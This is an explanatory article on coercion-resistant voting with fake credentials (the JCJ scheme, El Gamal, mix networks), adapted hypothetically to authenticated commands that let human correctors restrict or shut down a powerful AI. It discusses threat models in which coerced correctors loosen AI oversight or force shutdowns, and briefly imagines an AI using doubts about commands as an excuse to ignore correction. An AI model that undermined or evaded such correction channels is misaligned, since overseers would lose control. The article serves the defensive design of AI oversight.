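# Fake credentials that silently void coerced commands to correct an AI

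## What problem do fake credentials solve?

Fake credentials come from research on electronic voting. In these systems, each voter holds a secret value, the credential, and a vote counts only if it comes with the right value. A voter under threat can make up a different value and hand it over as the real one. When the person who made the threat votes with it, the system accepts the vote like any other, then discards it before the count without notifying the sender. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) introduced the idea, and several later voting systems build on it.

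Fake credentials may also be useful outside elections. Suppose that people one day entrust much of human civilisation to an AI steward, a superintelligent AI that might run the power grids, plan the supply of medicines and watch for new weapons. Someone must still be able to change its instructions, restrict it or shut it down, and the people with that right are its correctors. They act through correction commands, which are authenticated orders from a fixed list. A command takes effect once the required number of correctors, called the quorum, has approved it. Nobody has built an AI steward, and the voting research was about elections, so any conclusions drawn from it about correcting AI are inferences that hold only as far as the two settings are alike.

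### Why threaten a corrector?

A steward worth having would accept correction, a property AI safety researchers call corrigibility. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites a definition by Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible agent cooperates with shutdown and with changes to its goals despite having incentives to resist. It remains an open question whether anyone can build this into a system capable enough to resist. Developers already ask for a modest version. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes a list of behaviours wanted from Anthropic's Claude models, which says the models should leave people with a legitimate role free to correct AI systems, retrain them or switch them off.

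Fake credentials assume that the steward already obeys valid commands, so they don't help make it obey. But that obedience creates a weakness. An attacker who tries to trick the steward or break into its computers faces something more capable than any human. The steward is supposed to obey commands sent through the correction channel, however, so an attacker who controls enough correctors doesn't need to defeat it. The more reliably the steward obeys, the more an attacker gains by threatening a corrector.

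A coercer is anyone who uses threats or bribes to make a corrector act against their own judgement. One example might be a small group trying to seize a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group could do this with advanced AI, and that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. The paper points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI that could replace those people would end the dependence. A steward that answers to a quorum would stand in such a group's way, so the group might want correctors to approve a command that turns the steward to its own ends or switches it off for long enough to act. If the group had already gained control of the steward in some other way, it would want the correctors to stay silent.

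Cryptocurrency owners already face a version of this problem. Fortune (2025) reports that hacking a holder who has taken the right precautions is nearly impossible, and that criminals turn to physical coercion instead. *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (The Record, 2026) reports that the security company CertiK counted 52 such attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same months of 2025, and thinks both figures are probably too low. Attackers also threaten spouses, parents, children and employees, who tend to be less careful than the holder. The parallel is loose, since one key is often enough to move a fortune and a correction command would need several people, but command of a steward would be worth far more than any wallet. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists bribery and coercion among the threats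 to the staff who supervise today's AI.

A steward could protect its correctors, and probably should. But correctors who rely on it alone for their safety are poorly protected when the steward itself goes wrong.

### Why a password or a signing key is not enough

The most obvious safeguard is proof of who sent a command. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, explains that a stop command needs this proof because a system that obeys whoever plausibly asks "can be commandeered as easily as halted". It adds that authentication should operate independently of the agent that the command is meant to stop.

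Digital signatures are the usual way to authenticate a corrector's commands. Each corrector has a secret private key, which turns a message into a signature, and a public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature came from the matching private key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes signed orders to halt AI agents, including a version that requires valid signatures from *k* different people out of *n*. The paper acknowledges that a person with a valid key can sign any decision, including a malicious one, and the signature will verify. Requiring several signatures means a coercer must reach more people, but a signature made under coercion still verifies, because it proves only that somebody used the key.

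Signing keys even make the coercer's work easier. The coercer can demand the private key, sign a test message with it and check the result against the public key. If the check fails, the coercer immediately knows that the corrector has lied. Juels and colleagues identify this test as a weakness of voting schemes that give each voter a signing key. A password has the same weakness wherever the coercer can try to log in with it. Encrypting the ballot is not enough either, because voters may reveal their choices in return for a bribe or under threat, as Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) observe in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*. The coercer can also prepare an encrypted ballot in advance, order the voter to submit it, and look for it among the published ballots.

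In all these cases, the coercer can check whether the person obeyed. Without that check, a threat to punish disobedience has little force and a bribe is a poor investment. Researchers call a voting system coercion-resistant if a coercer cannot tell whether a voter obeyed, beyond what the published result reveals.

### What a coercer can demand

Before 2005, research on the problem focused on a narrower property, receipt-freeness. A voting system is receipt-free if a voter cannot prove to anyone how she voted, even if she wants to. This defeats a coercer who demands evidence that she voted for his candidate. Juels and colleagues listed three attacks that receipt-freeness does not defeat.

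One form of coercion is the forced random vote, in which the coercer makes the voter submit randomly composed ballot material. Perhaps neither of them learns which candidate it favours, but the voter's own choice is very likely lost. A Republican coercer, for example, would gain by doing this to voters in a heavily Democratic district. A coercer could likewise demand that a corrector pick from the list of commands by rolling dice. She would then seldom approve the command that her colleagues were trying to pass.

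Forced abstention is cruder. Many voting systems openly identify voters to show that only eligible people took part, so a coercer can tell someone to stay away and then check who voted. This may be the most dangerous demand for correctors. If there are *n* correctors and a command needs *k* approvals, *n* − *k* + 1 abstentions block every command. With nine correctors and a quorum of seven, a coercer must extort seven approvals to force a command through but only three abstentions to prevent one. Raising the quorum makes it harder to force a command through but easier to block one. Any defence against forced abstention needs an anonymous channel, which hides who sent a message. Juels and colleagues call this a minimum requirement for every coercion-resistant scheme.

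In the simulation attack, the coercer takes the voter's secret key after registration and votes in her place. Earlier receipt-free schemes were open to this because they let a coercer confirm that the key was genuine. In one, the election authority answered a correct signature with a signature of its own, so the coercer could have detected a false key. A coercer with a corrector's verified key could approve whatever he liked without her for as long as the key remained valid.

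### A value made for surrender

Suppose Ines is one of nine correctors, and the quorum is five. A man stops her outside her home, tells her the name of her son's school, and orders her to hand over her credential. He wants to use it to approve a command suspending the steward's watch over the power grid. Ines reads him a fake credential, a long number on her phone. He submits the approval with that number, and it appears in the public record as an encrypted entry like all the others. Later, the checkers, the people or bodies who can jointly tell real credentials from fake ones, process the entries. The number matches no real credential, so they drop his approval without learning that Ines was involved. That evening, alone, she can use her real credential to approve any commands she believes in.

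The same scheme protects her against the other demands. If the man had ordered her to choose a command at random, she could have done so in front of him with the fake credential. If he had ordered her to stay silent, she could have agreed and then sent her approval through the anonymous channel. The scheme also discourages bribery, because a corrector can sell a fake credential as easily as hand one over under threat.

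This works only if the man cannot test the number. The published list of real credentials, the roll, is encrypted, and he cannot decrypt it. Ines also needs some time alone. If a coercer can watch the voter for the whole voting period, Bernhard and colleagues write, "resistance is futile". Voters also need time alone in a system where a later vote replaces an earlier one.

A fake credential makes a coerced command ineffective without calling for help. It is easily confused with a duress alarm, a code that opens the door or pays out the money as usual but secretly calls for help. The best-known proposal for a duress alarm is the emergency PIN for cash machines, which in one version is the customer's own PIN typed backwards. Congress asked for a study of the idea, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no cash machine had ever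 used it. Staff at the agency also thought it might in some cases increase the danger to the customer, though they lacked the data to say by how much. With a fake credential, no police car arrives and reveals to the coercer that the victim has resisted. But no help comes either, so Ines's son is as exposed as before.

Burglar alarms with panic codes and ballots with fake credentials also face different opponents, as *Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) explains. A burglar wants to keep the silent alarm from going off. If the householder knows one normal code and one panic code, he gains nothing by making her enter both, because the panic code calls the police in either order. He does better to learn both codes and choose one at random, which avoids the alarm half the time. A vote coercer wants at least one vote that counts, so he can make a voter with two codes vote once with each,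 and one of the votes will be real. Two codes are therefore enough for a burglar alarm but not for a ballot, which needs an almost endless supply of fake values. In the scheme of Juels and colleagues, a voter can use any random value of the right form as a fake, so if a coercer asks for "the other one", she can invent another or repeat the same number.

### The cryptographic tools

Dropping a vote unnoticed while proving to everyone that the count is honest relies on public-key encryption. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. Juels and colleagues use a variant of El Gamal, a system whose plain form is simple enough to work through with small numbers.

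All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23. The public base is 2. The receiver picks a private key, say 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. To encrypt the message 6, a sender picks a random number, say 4, and sends two values: 2⁴ = 16, and 6 × 8⁴, which leaves 12. The receiver raises the first value to the power of the private key (16³ leaves 2) and divides the second by the result: 12 / 2 = 6. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key at that size on an ordinary computer.

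The random number makes the same message encrypt differently each time, so a coercer who holds a claimed credential cannot encrypt it and look for a match on the roll. Anyone can also change the encrypted form of a message without being able to read it, which cryptographers call re-encryption. For example, multiplying the 16 in the pair (16, 12) by 2 and the 12 by 8, then taking remainders after division by 23, gives (9, 4). This new pair looks unrelated to the old one but still decrypts to 6.

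A single holder of the private key could read everything, including the credentials, so the designs split the key among several holders. In the example, the key 3 could be split into shares of 1 and 2. The first holder computes 16¹ = 16 and the second computes 16², which leaves 3. Multiplying these results leaves 2, the number needed for decryption, without either holder revealing their share to the other. This simple split needs every holder to take part. More elaborate ones let any sufficiently large group decrypt. Juels and colleagues require a majority, so a coercer who has corrupted a minority of the holders can read nothing.

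Splitting the key protects secrecy but does not stop participants from cheating in their calculations, so the designs also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Suppose the receiver wants to prove that it knows the private key, 3, behind the public value 8. The receiver picks a random number, say 5, and announces the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 23, which is 9. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 2. The receiver answers with 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, and the verifier checks that 2¹¹ and 9 × 8² leave the same remainder, which is 1. With numbers of realistic size, somebody without the key has almost no chance of answering an unpredictable challenge. The exchange still reveals nothing about the key, because anyone who knew the challenge beforehand could have made up a first message and an answer to fit. In practice a fixed formula computes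 the challenge from the first message, so the verifier does not need to send one. Voters use such proofs to show that an encrypted vote names a candidate on the official list. Otherwise a coercer could order a voter to write in a nonsense string and then search the results for it. The same risk is a reason to choose correction commands from a fixed list.

Mix networks hide which sender submitted which message. A list of encrypted messages goes through a chain of servers, each of which re-encrypts every message, shuffles the list and passes it on. Tracing a message through the whole chain requires knowing every server's secret shuffle. Each server can also prove in zero knowledge that it has not added, removed or altered any message.

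The encrypted messages and the proofs go onto a public record, which voting researchers call a bulletin board. Participants can add to it, but nobody can change or erase what is already there. Outsiders can use it to recheck the whole count. The coercer can read it too, and will find the entry he sent with Ines's number there, unaltered.

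## How does a fake credential cancel a vote without anyone noticing?

JCJ, a scheme named after the initials of Juels and colleagues, checks every vote against the roll in the same way. It is hard to run this check in public, so that outsiders can verify the count, without letting the coercer see his own vote fail. JCJ shuffles the votes before checking them, and the check reveals only whether two credentials match.

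JCJ's original form is too slow for large elections, but later designs keep its structure. In *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?* (2024), Cortier, Gaudry and Yang report a weakness in JCJ but still call it the reference for anyone designing a coercion-resistant system.

### Keys and credentials

Before the election, the checkers jointly create a key pair, and only a majority of them together can use the private key. An official body also publishes the list of candidates and a random number that identifies the election.

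Requiring only a majority of the checkers, instead of all of them, protects against accidents as well as corruption. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which elects its board online, had to void an election in 2025 because a trustee lost a private key and nobody could decrypt the result. The association has since adopted a system in which any two of three keys are enough.

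The registrar confirms that a person is entitled to vote, picks a random value and sends it to her as her credential. The registrar also encrypts the value with the checkers' public key and puts the encrypted copy on the roll next to her name. Anyone can therefore see who has registered, but not what their credentials are.

The small-number version of El Gamal from earlier, with a private key of 3 and a public key of 8, shows what the roll contains. Suppose a voter called Ann receives the credential 9. The registrar picks the random number 5 and computes 2⁵, which leaves a remainder of 9. The registrar then multiplies Ann's credential by 8⁵, and 9 × 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 6. The registrar puts the pair (9, 6) on the roll beside Ann's name.

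JCJ assumes that the coercer cannot interfere with registration, that the registrar is honest, and that the credential reaches the voter through a channel nobody can tap, such as the post in a country where the post is safe. Later systems, such as Civitas, try to require less trust in the registrar. But the voter still needs a secret from before the threat, because otherwise a coercer who takes over in the last minutes of voting can do anything she could do. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) reaches this conclusion from the failure of another voting design, Loki, which it repairs by giving voters JCJ-style credentials before voting opens.

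### Casting a ballot

A JCJ ballot consists of an encrypted choice, an encrypted credential and some zero-knowledge proofs. It carries no name or signature, and the voter posts it to the public record through an anonymous channel.

When Ann votes, her device encrypts her credential again with a new random number. If that number is 2, the first part of the result is 2² = 4, and the second is the remainder of 9 × 8², which is 1. Her ballot then contains the pair (4, 1), which looks unrelated to the (9, 6) on the roll, though both pairs decrypt to 9.

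Now suppose a coercer has threatened Ann, and she has given him 13 as her credential. He encrypts it in the same way. If his random number is also 2, his ballot contains the pair (4, 4). The form of the two ballots doesn't show which one holds a real credential.

The proofs show that the choice is on the official list and that the sender knows both the choice and the credential inside the ballot. Without proof of knowing the credential, anyone could vote with an entry copied from the roll. A thief could take Ann's entry, (9, 6), and re-encrypt it by multiplying the 9 by 2 and the 6 by 8, which gives (18, 2). This pair also decrypts to 9, so a ballot containing it would match the roll. But the thief doesn't know Ann's credential and so can't prove knowledge of it, and the ballot fails.

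A proof must also be tied to one particular ballot, or a thief could copy it. JCJ ensures this by computing the challenge in each proof from the election's identifying number and both encrypted values in the ballot. Helios, an open-source online voting system, left the encrypted vote out of its challenges. Keeler and Smyth describe how a dishonest election authority could exploit this to make a single ballot count as several votes and still pass verification.

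### From ballots to a result

A small election shows how the count works. Ann, Ben and Cleo are on the roll with credentials 9, 3 and 12, and the candidates are Red and Blue. The coercer wants a vote for Red. Cleo stays at home, and seven ballots arrive in the order below. The table shows their contents, which the public sees only in encrypted form.

| Ballot | Sender | Credential inside | Choice | What happens to it |
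|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | 3 | Blue | Dropped in step 2, because ballot 4 replaces it |
| 2 | Coercer | 13 | Red | Dropped in step 2, because ballot 5 replaces it |
| 3 | Ann | 9 | Blue | Counted |
| 4 | Ben | 3 | Red | Counted |
| 5 | Coercer | 13 | Red | Dropped in step 4 |
| 6 | Outsider | 16 | Blue | Dropped in step 4 |
| 7 | Thief | Re-encrypted copy of Ann's roll entry | Red | Dropped in step 1 |

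When voting closes, the checkers go through five steps.

1. **Check the proofs.** The checkers discard any ballot with an invalid proof, which removes the thief's ballot. Anyone else can repeat this check.

2. **Remove duplicates.** The checkers compare the encrypted credentials in every pair of ballots, using a plaintext equivalence test, which shows whether two encrypted values are equal and nothing more. If two ballots contain the same credential, they keep one of them according to a rule fixed in advance, in this case the later one. Ben changed his mind, so his vote for Red replaces his vote for Blue. The coercer voted twice, perhaps to see what would happen, and his second ballot replaces his first. He would see the same thing if 13 were a real credential, because this step compares ballots only with each other and never with the roll.

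3. **Shuffle the ballots.** The four remaining ballots go through a mix network, and each choice stays with its credential. Until now the coercer could follow his ballot on the public record. Now he loses sight of it.

4. **Compare with the roll.** The checkers shuffle the roll as well, since otherwise a match would show that the person named beside the entry had voted, and a coercer could enforce abstention. They then test each ballot's credential against the entries on the shuffled roll until they find a match or run out of entries. Two ballots match and two do not, and the checkers discard the two that do not.

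5. **Decrypt the survivors.** The checkers decrypt the choices in the two remaining ballots and announce one vote for Red and one for Blue. They never decrypt a credential, or the choice in a discarded ballot.

The checkers have to remove duplicates before shuffling the ballots, while they still know which of Ben's came later. They have to wait until after the shuffle to compare ballots with the roll, because otherwise the coercer would see ballot 5 fail.

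The second step also shows why Ann is better off giving the coercer a fake credential than planning to vote again later. If she had given him her real credential and then used it herself, her ballot would have publicly matched his, and he would have known that someone else was voting with the same credential.

After the count, the coercer knows that two of the four shuffled ballots had bad credentials, but not whether one of them was his. The outsider's ballot helps Ann because without it there would have been only one bad ballot, and the coercer would have had good reason to think it was his. Juels and colleagues expect voters, authorities or outsiders to add some invalid ballots on purpose. Cortier and colleagues think honest voters alone may not supply enough of them, and also show that publicly removing duplicates can help a coercer.

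The result can also reveal Ann's deception. If Ben had stayed with Blue, Blue would have won two to none, and the coercer would have known that his vote for Red had not counted. Encryption can't prevent this when the election result is public.

### How to compare two credentials without reading them

The checkers could decrypt the credential in each ballot and look it up, but doing this in public would let the coercer see 13 among the rejected values. Doing it in private would require voters to trust whoever saw the credentials. The repaired version of Loki does it privately, with a server that reads the unencrypted credentials. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* finds that this makes the count more efficient than in a repaired version of JCJ but requires more trust in the server.

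JCJ instead uses the plaintext equivalence test. Jakobsson and Juels, in *Mix and Match* (2000), developed a version of it for computing with secret inputs, for example in auctions where the losing bids stay private. The test divides one El Gamal pair by another, which gives an encryption of one hidden value divided by the other. If the hidden values are equal, the answer is 1. The checkers can therefore tell whether two credentials are equal by decrypting the quotient, without decrypting either credential.

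When only remainders count, dividing by a number means multiplying by whatever number gives a product with remainder 1. For remainders after division by 23, dividing by 9 means multiplying by 18, because 9 × 18 = 162 leaves 1. Dividing by 6 means multiplying by 4, because 6 × 4 = 24 also leaves 1.

Ann's ballot contains (4, 1) and her roll entry is (9, 6). Dividing 4 by 9 gives 3, and dividing 1 by 6 gives 4, so the quotient is (3, 4). To decrypt it, the checkers raise 3 to the power of the private key, which gives 4, and divide the second number by that result. Since 4 / 4 = 1, the credentials match.

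The coercer's ballot contains (4, 4). Dividing it by the same roll entry gives (3, 16), which decrypts to 16 / 4 = 4. Since this is not 1, the credentials differ.

But the checkers cannot publish that 4, because it is the coercer's number, 13, divided by Ann's real credential. The coercer knows 13, so he could divide it by 4 and get her real credential, 9. Shuffling would make this harder, because he would not know which rejected ballot was his or whose roll entry it had been compared with. But he could still divide his number by every published quotient, and the results would include real credentials.

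The checkers prevent this by raising both numbers in the quotient to a secret random power before they decrypt it. The number 1 stays 1 whatever the power, while any other value becomes unpredictable. No single checker knows the power, because each picks only a part of it. Each checker raises both numbers to its own part and publishes the new pair with a proof that it used the same power for both. Multiplying the pairs together adds up the parts of the power.

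Suppose two checkers pick the powers 3 and 4 and, for simplicity, use them for both comparisons. The table shows the calculation.

| | Ann's ballot | Coercer's ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient | (3, 4) | (3, 16) |
| Raised to the power 3 | (4, 18) | (4, 2) |
| Raised to the power 4 | (12, 3) | (12, 9) |
| The two pairs multiplied | (2, 8) | (2, 18) |
| Decrypted | 1 | 8 |

The coercer now sees an 8 where he would have seen a 4. He cannot work back to the 4 without the total power, 7, and with numbers of realistic size he has no practical way to find it. He learns only that the two credentials differ.

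The powers the checkers pick must not cancel out. In this small example, the powers of 2 leave only eleven different remainders, and each remainder leaves 1 when raised to the power 11. If the checkers had picked 3 and 8, which add up to 11, every comparison would have come out as a match, including the coercer's. Jakobsson and Juels therefore make each checker commit to a power before seeing what the others have done. If at least one checker picks at random, the powers cancel one time in eleven here and practically never with numbers of realistic size.

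If all the checkers conspire, however, they can choose powers that cancel, so that a fake credential counts. Juels and colleagues want outsiders to be able to detect a false count even when every checker is corrupt, and they assume an equivalence test that anyone can verify. The version in *Mix and Match* needs one more check to meet that standard. When the powers cancel, the multiplied pair is always (1, 1), whatever the credentials were, so verifiers should not accept that pair as a match.

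### Why any random value works as a fake

A real credential is a random member of a group, which here means the set of values that the encryption works with. It has no check digit or hidden pattern. A voter can make a fake by picking another member at random, and the coercer cannot tell from the number itself that it is fake. The group in the small example has eleven members, so a random pick could easily be somebody's real credential. Real systems use groups so large that this practically never happens.

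The coercer also cannot look up the credential on the encrypted roll, and running the equivalence test requires key shares from a majority of checkers. He might order Ann to reveal the random number used to encrypt her credential, which would let him recompute her roll entry. But the registrar picked that random number and has no reason to tell her.

If a coercer comes back, Ann must give him the same fake credential as before. He cannot test whether a credential is real, but the registrar gives each voter only one, so two different values would prove that she had lied at least once. Two coercers who compared notes would also notice a difference, so she must give every coercer the same fake. She therefore has to remember it or store it somewhere.

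Neither voters nor coercers can test whether a credential is real. If Ann mistypes her real credential, she accidentally makes a fake, and the system shows no error message because a coercer could use the same message to test whatever she gave him. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) points out the more serious problem that a corrupt registrar in the original JCJ scheme could give a voter a fake credential, and she would have no way of knowing.

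Juels and colleagues suggest a partial remedy but leave it for future work. Voters could ask through an anonymous channel whether the authorities had processed their votes properly, and the authorities would make up suitable false answers for invalid credentials. This would deceive a coercer, but also an honest voter who had made a typing mistake.

### The game that defines success

JCJ defines coercion resistance through a game between a coercer and a voting system. Cryptographers often define security this way because it lets them specify exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as a win.

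The coercer first chooses some voters to control completely and learns their credentials. He then picks another voter as his target and decides which candidate she would like to vote for. The authors admit that it is odd to let a coercer decide what his victim wants, but a system that is safe even then is also safe in easier cases.

A coin toss that the coercer cannot see then decides what the target does. If it comes up heads, she evades him by giving him a fake credential and using her real one to vote for the named candidate. If it comes up tails, she obeys by handing over her real credential and not voting. The game thus covers a coercer who wants to vote in her place as well as one who wants her to abstain.

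The remaining voters cast their ballots. The coercer knows only how likely each pattern of votes is, including possible abstentions and invalid ballots. He may post any ballots, including some with the credential he received. The checkers publish the result and their proofs. The coercer then studies the whole public record and guesses whether the coin came up heads or tails.

The definition compares the real coercer with one in an ideal election, who sees only the result. The system is coercion-resistant if the real coercer's chance of guessing correctly is practically the same as the ideal one's. The ideal coercer may be right more than half the time, which is the rate for blind guessing, because the result alone may help him, as it would have done if Blue had won by two votes to none. If the result alone allows a correct guess 60 per cent of the time, for example, access to all the ballots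 and proofs should not noticeably improve on 60 per cent. More precisely, as the keys get longer, the gap between the two chances must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length.

The game does not cover some forms of coercion. In it, the coercer makes his demands from a distance, so he does not stand behind the voter all day or monitor her computer. He also cannot interfere with her registration or shut down the election.

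### How strong is the proof?

Juels and colleagues prove that JCJ meets their definition if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. Under this common cryptographic assumption, somebody who knows a public base *g* and sees *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*, but not the secret exponents *a* and *b*, has no efficient way to tell *gᵃᵇ* from a random member of the group. El Gamal hides a message by multiplying it by a number like *gᵃᵇ*, so if that number looks random, the encrypted message does too.

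The proof shows that a coercer who did better in the real game than in the ideal one could be used to break the assumption. The coercer takes part in a simulated election, where all the honest voters' encrypted values come from four given numbers that are either linked by a common secret power or unrelated. If the numbers are linked, the simulation is indistinguishable from a real election. If they are unrelated, the encrypted values hide their contents perfectly, and the coercer learns no more than in the ideal game. Any difference in how well he guesses would therefore reveal whether the numbers were linked, which the assumption rules out.

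To count the coercer's ballots, the simulation must be able to decrypt them, even when encrypted values come from the four given numbers. Plain El Gamal does not allow this, so JCJ uses a modified version with two bases and a two-part private key. In the small example, the bases could be 2 and 3 and the key parts 6 and 1. The public key is then 2⁶ × 3¹, which again leaves 8. With the random number 2, Ann's credential turns into three numbers instead of two: 2² = 4, 3² = 9, and 9 × 8², which leaves 1. To decrypt them, the checkers compute 4⁶ × 9¹, which leaves 18, and divide 1 by 18 to get 9. The equivalence test works as before, with three numbers to divide.

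The proof is an outline, and it assumes that the mix network, the equivalence test and the decryption work perfectly. It also depends on El Gamal encryption, and Keeler and Smyth explain that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem that keeps El Gamal secure. This matters more for a threatened voter than for most users of encryption, because the roll and the ballots are public and permanent. A coercer who kept a copy might be able to decrypt them years later and learn that she gave him a fake credential.

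Researchers have also criticized the definition. In *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, Haines and Smyth (2019) examined four formal definitions, including JCJ's, and judged all but one unsuitable. Keeler and Smyth write that JCJ's appears to need a patch before any system can satisfy it. In the original paper, the definition lets the ideal coercer see only the result, but the proof also gives him the number of ballots the checkers dropped for bad credentials. That number can matter because it rises by one when the coercer votes with a fake credential.

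Cortier and colleagues object that the definition is too weak because it does not properly account for people who vote more than once or for invalid ballots that the authorities add. They propose a stricter definition and a modified system, CHide, which they prove satisfies it. CHide keeps JCJ's fake credentials but hides which ballots are duplicates and which credentials are invalid until after the shuffle.

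## What would the same design look like for commands that correct an AI?

A correction command that needs several approvals is a small election, so most of JCJ applies with little more than a change of names. But nobody appears to have published a design that applies JCJ or its successors to correcting an AI, so any adaptation has to start from the voting papers. *Civitas*, by Clarkson, Chong and Myers, describes a prototype based on JCJ and lists more of the jobs involved in such an election, from drawing up the ballot to closing the poll.

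| In an election | In the correction of an AI steward |
|---|---|
| Voter | Corrector |
| Registrar | Registrar |
| Candidate list | Fixed list of commands, including "no change" |
| Ballot | Encrypted choice of command with an encrypted credential |
| Supervisor, who opens and closes the poll | A published timetable, or whoever may open a decision window |
| Polling period | Decision window |
| Talliers | Checkers |
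| Tally | Quorum result: whether any command has enough valid approvals |
| The winner takes office | The steward carries out the command |

The list is fixed so that no coercer can demand a recognisable wording. It might range from slowing the steward down to switching it off. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill about today's AI systems, names similar measures for regulators to consider, including slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

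In JCJ, the checkers decrypt every valid choice and announce the totals. A steward only needs to know whether a command has reached the quorum, so the checkers could in principle keep the exact count secret and give the coercer less information.

The steward receives the finished result with its proofs and has no say in which approvals count. Research on shutdown is mostly about whether an AI would obey. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), for example, describes the task as designing agents that shut down on request in the relevant circumstances and do not try to prevent the request. Fake credentials determine what counts as a request, which has to be settled before the question of obedience arises. When a coerced approval fails, the steward disobeys nobody, because that approval never became part of a valid command. The choice of checkers matters so much partly because a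 steward that had to judge for itself which commands came from frightened people would have a ready excuse for ignoring any command it disliked.

### Seven correctors, four approvals

Suppose Ines now belongs to a panel of seven correctors with a quorum of four. A coercer needs four members either to force a command through or to block one, so neither attack is easier than the other.

A 24-hour decision window opens on a proposal to suspend the steward's watch over the power grid. Three correctors support it, and the man who threatened Ines wants her to be the fourth. She gives him her fake credential, and he uses it to approve the suspension. That night, alone, she submits "no change" with her real credential. The remaining three correctors also choose "no change", and an outsider adds two deliberately invalid dummy commands.

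The public record now holds ten encrypted entries. When the window closes, the checkers verify the proofs, look for duplicate credentials and find none. They shuffle the entries and compare them with the shuffled roll. Seven match, and the checkers drop the other three, which are the man's approval and the two dummies. That leaves three valid approvals, one short of the quorum, so the steward keeps watching the grid. If Ines had held an ordinary signing key, the man could have tested it and used it to get the fourth approval.

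Her fake credential changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other six correctors approve. If two or fewer approve, the command fails anyway, and if four or more approve, it passes whatever she does. The fake removes one forced approval, but it cannot stop a bad command that enough of her colleagues sincerely support.

Now suppose the steward has begun to misdirect medicines. Ines and three colleagues want to restrict it, and the man orders her to stay silent. She agrees, waits until he has gone and approves the restriction with her real credential. Hers is the fourth valid approval, so the restriction takes effect. The fake credential helps here only if he also demands her credential, since she can give him the fake. The anonymous channel and the time she has alone protect her. Voiding stops forced approvals from counting, but to overcome forced silence, the corrector must still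 be able to submit a real approval.

A small panel has the advantage of keeping the count manageable. Juels and colleagues warn that the work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters, so their scheme is practical only for small elections. For ten entries and seven correctors, the checkers need at most 45 equivalence tests to find duplicates and 70 to compare the entries with the roll. An election with a million ballots would need about half a trillion tests for the duplicates alone.

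### Coerced loosening and coerced shutdown

Voiding works best for commands that loosen control of the steward, such as those that lift a restriction, end monitoring or let new people give it instructions. If the checkers void a coerced approval of such a command, the steward stays under its existing rules. Keeping those rules for another day usually does little harm if they were acceptable yesterday, and correctors who actually want the change can try again in the next window.

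Shutdown is less simple, since engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice. The simplest stop mechanism in *The Law of Stop* is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. In February 2026 a man got caught at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He later died. For a machine like that, obeying a doubtful stop command is much better than ignoring one, so silently dropping stop commands would be a bad idea.

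A steward is more like a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, as the same article explains. If a steward runs the power grids and plans the supply of medicines, switching it off without a backup could kill people. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) similarly objects to the American bill, arguing that compulsory kill switches would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. A group trying to seize a state could therefore use a forced shutdown as a weapon, and voiding the coerced approvals would keep the power on.

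But voiding poses a risk for shutdowns that it mostly doesn't pose for loosening. If the steward really is going wrong and the fourth honest corrector mistypes her credential, the checkers drop her approval as they would a fake. The shutdown then fails without warning her, and there may be no later window for another attempt.

One response would be to add a short, reversible pause to the list, with backups taking over essential work, and give it a lower quorum than a full shutdown. If two of seven correctors could order a pause with signing keys, a coercer would need only two victims. If his victims hand over fake credentials instead, he needs two correctors who agree with him or sell him their real ones. Fake credentials could make it safer to let a few people stop the steward briefly, but only if threatened correctors use them.

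### Where the analogy strains

A coercer can study a panel of seven correctors much more easily than an electorate. Juels and colleagues point out that every voting scheme depends on the coercer's uncertainty about how other people will behave. If he knows that the other 100 voters will all vote, he can infer from a total of 101 that his victim disobeyed an order to abstain. In a small panel, he may know each corrector's opinions from speeches, colleagues or past decisions. Dummy commands can make him unsure how many invalid entries came from victims, but they don't reduce what he knows about the other six correctors' opinions.

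The coercer can also spend far more on each victim than someone trying to swing a national election, who must usually reach many voters and can't watch them all. If he needs one more corrector, he could have her followed for weeks or place a person in her household. JCJ assumes that coercion happens at a distance, which is reasonable for mass vote-buying but may be too optimistic here.

A correction command also changes what the AI does, which can help a coercer tell whether a credential was fake. In a large election, one vote rarely changes the result, so a coercer can learn little from it about any one voter. But in the panel of seven, Ines's approval decides the outcome about 31 per cent of the time if each of the others is as likely to approve as not. Even if the checkers published no totals, the man could watch what the steward did next. A failed shutdown is especially easy to notice,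 because the steward keeps running. He might have more trouble finding out whether it had stopped watching a particular laboratory.

Urgent commands are a separate problem, because the checkers must wait until a window closes so that the shuffle can hide the man's entry among others. Some orders leave little time for that. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and *The Law of Stop* cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down.

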